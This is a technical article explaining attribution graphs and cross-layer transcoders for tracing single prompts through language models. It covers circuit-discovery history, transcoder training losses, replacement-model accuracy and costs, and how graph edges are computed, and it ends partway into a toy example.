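# Attribution graphs: tracing single prompts with a replacement model trained on the whole language model

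## Two ways to analyse a language model, and how attribution graphs combine them

An attribution graph maps the internal steps a language model took to produce its output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, learned units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that begin with a certain letter. Its arrows show how strongly one node raised or lowered the value of another. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by analysing their internal computations.

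Attribution graphs combine two older ways of analysing a language model. In task-specific analysis, researchers pick one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the components that produce it. In model-wide analysis, they try to split all of a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, without picking a behaviour first. Attribution graphs use these parts to explain a single output, much as task-specific work would.

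### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At every token position the model then keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own output back, in two steps. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write them:

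$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers added. This sum is easy to split into separate contributions.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head has two parts that researchers can study separately. The QK part (for query and key) compares the current position with earlier ones and sets how much weight each earlier one gets. The OV part (for output and value) determines what information the head moves from those positions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the last word can put its weight on "Mary" through QK and copy the name to the last position through OV.

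The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The nonlinearity makes MLPs hard to analyse because the effect of one input depends on the others.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Many papers in this literature study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, because it is small enough to examine closely. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

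### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons would be the natural parts to put in a diagram, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the first of Anthropic's two March 2025 papers, gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

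For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. The neurons' activations define a plane, and each concept is an arrow from its centre, 120 degrees from the other two. When one concept is present, a reading along its own arrow gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. The three concepts can therefore be told apart as long as they seldom occur together. If all three occur at once, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Each neuron also takes part in representing several concepts, so nobody can identify a concept from one neuron alone.

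Ameisen and colleagues point out that larger units, such as whole attention heads and MLP layers, also play many unrelated roles across different texts.

### Explaining one task at a time

Task-specific work has mostly used coarse units and asked narrow questions. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, where the right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and items. The number they set out to explain was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

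To find the responsible parts, they used a form of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a normal sentence and on a corrupted one, which here has three unrelated names and so no right answer. The researcher then runs the model on the normal sentence again, but replaces one head's output with its output on the corrupted sentence. If the logit difference drops sharply, that head carried information the task needs. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen routes through the model.

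The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. Three late heads directly raise the logit of the correct name; they attend mostly to the indirect object and copy it. Four earlier heads keep those three from attending to the repeated name, and these four depend on heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit, the subgraph of the model that performs the task, has 26 heads. It amounts to a short algorithm: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

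The team then tested the circuit as a whole. They ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with an average over corrupted sentences. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The circuit did less well on a harder test, which checked whether it was complete. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should do the same damage to both, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original logit difference. Redundancy complicates tests of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads took over. They also left the MLPs out of their analysis, although removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the behaviour.

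Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search. Their algorithm starts with every connection in the model and works back from the output towards the input. It tries cutting each connection by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold, the connection stays cut. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

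This approach is attractive because its explanations can be shown to be wrong. Each explanation gets a score, and each claim about a component comes with an intervention. Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally.

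But someone has to choose the task beforehand, so the approach misses behaviours that no one thought to look for. The automated version also identifies parts only by their layer and head numbers, so a human still has to work out what each one does.

The results also depend on how researchers measure them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation procedures of seven published studies and found no two alike. When they rescored the indirect-object circuit using other reasonable procedures, its faithfulness score, originally 87%, rose above 100% under some and fell below 0% under others.

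Some of this comes from the choice of ablation, not from measurement error. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built by hand to compute what share of a string consists of the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the connection is not part of the circuit. But it counts as part of the circuit if the value is replaced with zeros, because the computation then loses information it needs. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, since the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

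The circuit also depends on how the prompts are worded. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the causal importance of a connection varies widely between inputs, even when computed exactly, and that new samples, paraphrases or changed settings can give very different circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied the effect of paraphrasing on one task, making a verb agree with its subject. They extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts fell into two groups according to template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Because a task can be phrased in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that a comprehensive circuit for a task can be found.

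Circuits with different connections can still implement the same mechanism, though. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, yet they worked on each other's inputs, and in every model but the smallest a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The prompt format stayed the same throughout, so this does not overturn the result on templates. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which treats a circuit as the product of eight analytic choices, reports less reassuring results. Its circuits are more stable than random ones of equal size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42) but functionally uncorrelated with one another. It seems fair to conclude that these circuits carry real information, but that calling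 one of them "the" circuit for a task is an overstatement.

### One dictionary for all text

Model-wide analysis drops the task and goes after better units. Its main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to copy a model's internal activity. Given a vector $x$ from somewhere inside the model, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

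where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises bad copies, and the second penalises activity in $z$, which drives most of its entries to zero. So $z$ has far more entries than $x$, but only a few of them are active on any given token. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in the model's activity that the feature stands for. If the superposition story is right, these directions should lie closer to the model's concepts than its neurons do. Together they form one dictionary for all text.

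This doesn't require anyone to specify a task, because the training text is general. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind for 50 random autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged 38 of them interpretable, eight possibly interpretable and four uninterpretable. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues see such methods as useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, since the mechanisms inside a model are often hard to guess in advance. Targeted experiments can come later.

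The dictionaries take a lot of computing to train, and they never capture all of the model's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists other problems: features that never activate, duplicate features, single concepts that split across several features, and dictionaries that change when trained from a different random seed.

A more basic limitation for tracing a computation is that an autoencoder describes what a model represents but not how the model computed it. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is active before an MLP layer and another feature is active after it. The layer's neurons lie between the two. Each feature is typically a blend of very many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. A researcher can measure the effect on one input by taking the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier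 one, but that gradient runs through the MLP and changes with the input. As Dunefsky and colleagues observe, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish feature might be active in another sentence without having this effect. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but doesn't show what happened on any one of them.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues got around this with a transcoder, a sparse network that has the same two equations as an autoencoder but learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Others had proposed the idea earlier without exploring it, and Ge and colleagues published a related approach in the same year, 2024. Once a transcoder replaces each MLP, the analysis can connect features to other features without including the MLP's neurons.

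The gain shows in a line of algebra. How active a later feature becomes depends on the dot product of its encoder vector, $f_{\text{enc}}$, with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum, and one term of that sum is what an earlier feature wrote, namely its activation $z$ times its decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$. The earlier feature's direct contribution is therefore

$$z \times (f_{\text{dec}} \cdot f_{\text{enc}})$$

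The product separates a task-specific factor, $z$, which depends on the prompt, from a model-wide factor, the bracket, which depends only on trained weights and so is the same for every prompt. For contributions that travel through an attention head, a similar formula multiplies the weight the head gives to the earlier position by the output of the head's OV part for the vector there. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention pattern as given, so the formula does not explain why the head gave that position its weight.

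The researchers tested the method on a random feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, tracing its inputs without looking at any text on which it is active. The inputs they found were a semicolon at the current token and, before it, an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations. When they then looked at the text, the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

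Transcoders also matched or beat autoencoders in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though Dunefsky and colleagues lacked the resources to tune either kind exhaustively. They acknowledge that a few qualitative case studies are limited evidence for a general method.

### What Anthropic added in March 2025

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues based their method on a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This gives simpler graphs but takes considerable compute to train. Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions produces a replacement model that runs on any prompt.

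The replacement model alone only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed and freeze the attention patterns, which makes the outputs match the original exactly on that prompt. The attribution graph records the direct linear effects inside this corrected version and is pruned to the parts that matter most for the output. Because the corrected version could still reach the same output by different steps, the researchers also perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

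The companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a frontier model at the time. Lindsey and colleagues count ten investigations in it, on behaviours such as multi-step reasoning, planning and the inhibition of hallucinations. Several groups have since rebuilt the tools for small open models. In one graph from Google's Gemma-2-2B, for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas lead to features that promote "Austin", and a shortcut also runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

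Some of the earlier objections to circuits don't apply to attribution graphs. Drawing a graph requires no template or corrupted prompts; each arrow represents the source feature's effect compared with having that feature switched off. Other objections may apply again. Wu and colleagues note that circuit researchers had already tried studying single prompts, and moved to sets of prompts because one prompt gave little insight into how a model handles a task in general.

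The question is whether the combination keeps the strengths of both approaches or inherits their weaknesses. The strengths it would have to keep are these:

- a researcher can trace any prompt without defining a task first;
- the units have labels that a person can read and check;
- the explanation covers how features act on one another, as well as which ones are present;
- experiments on the original model can show that the explanation is wrong.

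And these are the weaknesses it might inherit:

- the dictionary is expensive to train and reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly;
- whole parts of the computation may stay out of view, as the MLPs did in the indirect-object circuit;
- the result may depend on the researcher's choices of method;
- an account of one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase, let alone for the task.

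## The model-wide part: training a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has to reproduce the output of every MLP layer in a language model from a small number of active features. Researchers train it once per model, before they choose any prompt to study.

### The encoder and the decoders

The features come in layers, one set for each MLP layer of the model. Take a single token, and let $x^{\ell}$ be the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations of that layer's features as

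$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature. Multiplying the matrix by $x^{\ell}$ gives one score per feature, and the score is high when the stream points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 2 stays 2 and a score of 0.3 becomes 0, whereas an ordinary ReLU would keep the 0.3. Dropping weak scores loses little, because a barely active feature is often responding to something unrelated to its main concept.

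So far this is the same as a per-layer transcoder. The difference lies in the output. If $y^{\ell}$ is the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, the CLT's reconstruction of it is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum has one term at layer 1 and ten at layer 10, because the features of layers 1 through 10 all contribute there. Suppose a feature in layer 3 has an activation of 2. The CLT adds twice the feature's layer-3 decoder vector to the reconstruction at layer 3, twice its layer-4 decoder vector at layer 4, and so on up to the last layer. The activation is the same at each of these layers because the encoder runs only once, but the decoder vectors can point in different directions.

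This requires many decoders. Anthropic's 18-layer test model has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT has 17 encoder matrices and 153 decoder matrices.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders together so as to minimise the sum of two quantities. The first is the reconstruction loss:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

This is the squared distance between the CLT's version of each MLP output and the real one, summed over all $L$ layers. It doesn't depend on the model's final prediction, so a CLT that led to the right next token through wrong intermediate outputs would still have a high loss. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching the outputs at every layer makes the CLT less likely to compute the answer differently from the model, though they say they cannot guarantee it.

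The second quantity is the sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of one feature, and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about 1 to the sum, however strong its activation. Raising the number inside the brackets from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.005. The whole sum is therefore close to the number of active features. The penalty in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, $\|z\|_1$, keeps growing with the activation, so it also pushes the activations of useful features too low.

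The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser.

Researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, because early trials suggested this gave readable graphs. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to raise $\lambda$ for larger dictionaries because the number of active features otherwise went up.

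The exact choice of activation function doesn't seem to matter very much. Lindsey and colleagues tried several on GPT-2 and found JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK (which keeps only the K highest scores) all reasonable. JumpReLU did best for CLTs but needed more tuning, and poor settings left many features that never activated. They also advise against doing all the sparsifying during training. They estimate that the CLT should have five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants in the finished graph, and that pruning should remove the rest.

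### Why one feature writes to many layers

In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, and each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading from it. Information that stays the same size therefore becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. The model has to add this information repeatedly to keep it readable, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that MLPs in many layers do this. A CLT can represent all of these repetitions with one feature, whereas a per-layer transcoder needs a separate feature for each.

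One example is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with features in layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it hides whatever the model did between the layers on that path.

Merging features this way reduces the sparsity penalty. A strongly active feature adds about 1 to the penalty whether it writes to one layer or to seventeen, whereas seven separate Copenhagen features would add about 7. Some features still write mainly to one or a few layers, while others have strong outputs all the way to the final layer, and most are somewhere in between.

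Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear and the connections carry earlier information through this linear part. If so, a per-layer transcoder with an added linear bypass should do about as well as a cross-layer one. In their tests on GPT-2, the bypass reduced the reconstruction error but generally made the resulting graphs less complete.

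### Running the model on its own reconstructions

At each layer of the replacement model, the encoder computes features from the current residual stream, and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ goes into the stream instead of the MLP's output. The attention heads work as usual and compute their own attention patterns.

During training, the CLT received residual streams only from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives streams that its own reconstructions have altered. If the reconstruction at layer 1 is slightly wrong, the error stays in the stream, and the attention heads and the encoder at layer 2 both work from a slightly wrong input. The reconstruction at layer 2 then combines the error caused by that input with the error the CLT would make even on clean input. Both errors carry over to layer 3. As the stream becomes less like the training data, the encoders become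 less reliable and the errors compound.

One remedy is to train on the predictions of the whole replacement model as well. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using per-layer transcoders with the linear bypass. The KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and GPT-2's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. But the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph can trace back to the input through features alone, fell from 0.723 to 0.705, and they did not pursue the idea. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an open training library, reports that optimising the replacement score directly gave unstable and noisy results. So a replacement model that predicts better does not necessarily give better graphs, and these studies found no training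 target that reliably improves both.

### How close the copy comes

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. These are the results for the largest one on each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

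The error is relative to the size of the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. Fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. Larger dictionaries reduced the error on both models. Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the other model's and uses almost three times as many per token, but its error is nearly twice as large. More capable models may be harder to reconstruct, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

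These errors come from running the CLT on clean input. To see how much they matter when they compound, Ameisen and colleagues ran the full replacement model and checked how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. They used short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. The replacement for the 18-layer model matched on about half of these tokens. Barez and colleagues still report about 50% in their 2026 survey.

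The filter makes the test harder, because a small disturbance can change the top token when the original model is unsure. The match over all tokens would probably be higher than 50%. The test also leaves out every token that the original model got wrong, so it doesn't measure how well the replacement model reproduces mistakes. The 50% applies only to the 18-layer model. Haiku's CLT has a considerably larger reconstruction error, so there is no reason to assume that it does as well.

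### A match of 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks far better. They studied how language models store, update and retrieve facts about a user, using public transcoders for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they report that the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time, which amounts to 148 of the 150 prompts they tested (50 for each of the three memory operations).

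Mao and colleagues' results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, so they don't show that public transcoders are now twice as good. Mao and colleagues used large per-layer transcoders rather than a CLT, with 163,840 features in each of 28 layers, or about 4.6 million for a very small model. Their prompts follow fixed templates and stop partway through a piece of structured output, where few continuations make sense. For one of the three operations, the model only has to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately removed the tokens on which their model was most confident.

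It's also unclear which version of the replacement model Mao and colleagues tested. When they describe how they build their graphs, they define it as the corrected version, with frozen attention and added error terms. That version matches the original model by construction, so a high score would be almost no evidence of the transcoders' quality. If they left the error terms out, 98.7% is a good result on a narrow kind of prompt. They use the score to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, but that argument only works if the error terms were absent. A fair comparison with Anthropic's figure would require running both dictionaries without error terms on the same kind of filtered text.

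### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train CLTs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take roughly 210 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take 3,844 hours on one H100, or about 20 days on eight. Each CLT needs to be trained only once, since every later graph uses the same one. But training time rises steeply, here by a factor of 18 for a model four and a half times as large.

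The decoders account for much of this, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Researchers also have to train all the layers of a CLT together, while they can train per-layer transcoders a few at a time. Storage is another obstacle, because a CLT trains on the model's internal activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. Lindsey and colleagues put the requirement at over 130 terabytes for 1 billion tokens from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

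Draye and colleagues designed CLT-Forge to reduce the storage and computation this training needs. Compression reduced the stored activations for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to around 4. The library also skips inactive features during decoding, which saves a lot of computation once only a hundred or so are active. They used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about a million in total. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s (136 H100-hours), which is well within reach of a university group. The CLTs they trained for this model and for GPT-2 explain around 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

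### Which CLTs are open

Haiku's CLT remains proprietary, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that generates attribution graphs for open models, along with an interactive website hosted by Neuronpedia. The first release worked with per-layer transcoders, and support for CLTs came later. Besides CLT-Forge, the research group EleutherAI and others have released open libraries for training.

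Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used six open CLTs to test whether one of Anthropic's findings, that Haiku plans its rhymes in advance, extends to small models:

| Language model | Released by | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss (a user name) | 426,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss | 2.5 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss | 524,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI | 16,000 per layer |
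| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI | 20,000 per layer |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI | 20,000 per layer |

Jacopin describes them as ten to two thousand times narrower than Haiku's. The upper figure seems to come from comparing a single layer of a Qwen3 CLT with all the layers of Anthropic's. The smallest CLT for Qwen3-0.6B has about 450,000 features across its 28 layers, so the six are more like 12 to 70 times narrower. That gap is still large, and none of these CLTs belongs to a model close to the size of current commercial ones. Not every release has an open licence, either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a standard licence for each of the other transcoder sets it used, but used the mntss CLTs with the author's permission.

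The same paper used other sets of transcoders for larger models, up to 14 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family and 27 billion in the Gemma 3 family. Researchers outside the big companies who want to study models of this size will mostly have to do without the cross-layer connections, unless they train their own CLT. They also can't repeat Anthropic's work on Haiku, and Jacopin notes that nobody outside the company has checked the rhyme-planning experiment from end to end.

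### How far training is free of a task

Neither loss depends on a task, but the features can still be useful for particular tasks. Lindsey and colleagues describe a test by Goodfire, an interpretability company, of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The CLT had relevant features without any special training on dates. One was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11; it suppressed numbers below 11 and promoted larger ones.

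Which features exist still depends on the training text. The CLT has a limited number of features, and training tends to produce those that reduce the loss most across the whole text. A concept that appears in one token out of a billion barely affects the loss, so it may not get a feature even if the language model represents it well. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent.

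The choice of training text therefore affects which behaviours will be visible later. Ameisen and colleagues used only pretraining text for the 18-layer model, which had only been pretrained. For Haiku, they added finetuning data, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without it, the CLT would presumably have had fewer features for behaviours like refusals, which are prominent in their case studies. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, so it probably has gaps in how it represents the model's handling of Polish or computer code.

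Ameisen and colleagues noticed that features were more specific in CLTs with larger dictionaries, so a single broad concept could be spread over many narrow features. A smaller CLT may be better for studying the broad concept, but it reconstructs less of what the model does.

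## The single-prompt part: building the graph

With a trained transcoder, a researcher can pick any prompt and ask how the model arrived at its next token. The replacement model's errors compound, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model, and compute the graph from it.

### Three changes to the replacement model

The researcher runs the original model on the prompt once, records its internal values, and uses them to change the replacement model in three ways.

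The local replacement model keeps the attention patterns from the original run. Normally, a change in the residual stream can alter both the information a head moves and the positions it moves that information from. With the patterns fixed, a head that gave "Mary" a weight of 0.8 in the original run always gives that token 0.8.

The normalisation denominators, which the model divides the residual stream by to rescale it for each layer, stay fixed too. If a stream has just two numbers, 3 and 4, its length is 5, so the layer receives 0.6 and 0.8. If an earlier feature then adds 9 to the first number, the length rises to about 12.6 and the layer receives the second number as 0.32, even though the feature didn't change it. With the denominator fixed at 5, the layer still receives the second number as 0.8, and the effect of each contribution no longer depends on the others.

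The last change is to add back the reconstruction errors. At every layer and token position, the error is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The local replacement model adds this error vector to the reconstruction as a constant. The errors are specific to one input, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of whether Qwen3 models choose words in advance. If a single word of the prompt changes, the researcher has to record everything again.

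### Why the match is exact

Both models start from the same token vectors. In the first layer the heads have the same weights and the same OV parts, so they add the same vectors to the stream. The encoder therefore reads the same stream as in the original run, and its reconstruction is off by exactly the recorded error. Adding the error gives

$$\hat{y}^{1} + (y^{1} - \hat{y}^{1}) = y^{1}$$

The stream entering the second layer is then also the same, and this argument applies to every later layer, up to the logits. Errors can't compound, because each layer's error is corrected before the next layer reads the stream.

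This argument holds regardless of the transcoder's quality. A transcoder with random weights would match perfectly, and so would one with no active features, because the error vectors would then contain the full MLP outputs. The exact match is built in, so it is not evidence that the original model computes its answer the way the graph suggests. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can move away from it elsewhere.

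The match helps in practice because the feature activations in the graph come from the original model's residual streams, not from streams that earlier errors have distorted.

The error vectors alone would be enough for the match, because with identical streams the heads and the normalisation would compute the recorded values anyway. The purpose of freezing the heads and the normalisation is to make the direct effects linear. If a feature writes twice as much, its direct effect on every later feature doubles. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.

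### Four kinds of node

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | the vector of one input token | no | yes |
| Feature | one active feature at one token position | yes | yes |
| Error | what the transcoder missed at one layer and position | no | yes |
| Output | one candidate for the next token | yes | no |

A feature gets one node for each position where it is active, so an inactive feature gets none. With 88 active features per token and 17 MLP layers, as in the 18-layer model, a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes.

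Most tokens in the vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next, so a graph needs only a few output nodes. The open library in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) creates output nodes for the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten nodes. Hanna and Ameisen measure each output node relative to the average logit over the whole vocabulary. This makes sense because raising all logits by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged.

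### What an edge measures

Dunefsky and colleagues' formula multiplies activation by the dot product of decoder and encoder, and it covers two features at the same position. Attribution graphs need a more general formula because a cross-layer feature writes at several layers and attention heads can carry its output to other positions.

The residual stream that a target feature $t$ reads is a sum of vectors that came from tokens, features and errors. Each vector can take many routes from where it entered the stream to where $t$ reads it. At each step, it either stays in the stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the frozen attention weight. The fixed denominators only rescale the result. All of these operations are linear, so a single matrix $J$, the frozen Jacobian, can represent all the routes between two points. No route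 runs through an MLP, because the features and error nodes replace the MLPs.

The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions. The sum covers every layer at which $s$ writes before $t$ reads.

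Suppose $s$ is in layer 3 and $t$ is in layer 6 at the same position, with no attention head involved. The decoder vectors of $s$ for layers 3, 4 and 5 contribute to the edge, but the one for layer 6 does not, because $t$ reads its input before layer 6 writes its output. If the dot products of those three vectors with the encoder vector of $t$ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total weight is 0.6. If $s$ has an activation of 2.0, the edge is 1.2. The graph records only this total, not the layers it came from.

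Edges from embedding and error nodes use the same formula, with the token vector or error vector in place of the activation times the decoder vector. A negative edge means that the source lowered the target.

The target's score before its threshold, its pre-activation $h_t$, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream. Because the stream is the sum of everything that arrived, the pre-activation is the sum of the incoming edges:

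$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The edges into each feature, plus a constant if the transcoder has bias terms, account for the feature's whole pre-activation, although some of it may come from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

This calculation also takes little compute. Hanna and colleagues point out that finding important features by switching them off one at a time takes one model run per feature, and that earlier shortcuts based on gradients gave only estimates. Here the computer carries the encoder vector of $t$ backwards through the frozen model and, at each earlier node, takes its dot product with whatever that node wrote. One backward pass gives all the edges into $t$, and they are exact as long as the frozen values hold. Hanna and Ameisen needed a few seconds per prompt for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. To save memory,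 they limited the graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

As in Dunefsky and colleagues' work, the edges don't explain why a head attended where it did.

### A toy graph

A graph with six nodes is enough to show how the numbers work. It has one token $E$, two features $s$ and $t$, two error nodes $e_1$ and $e_2$, and one output $Y$.

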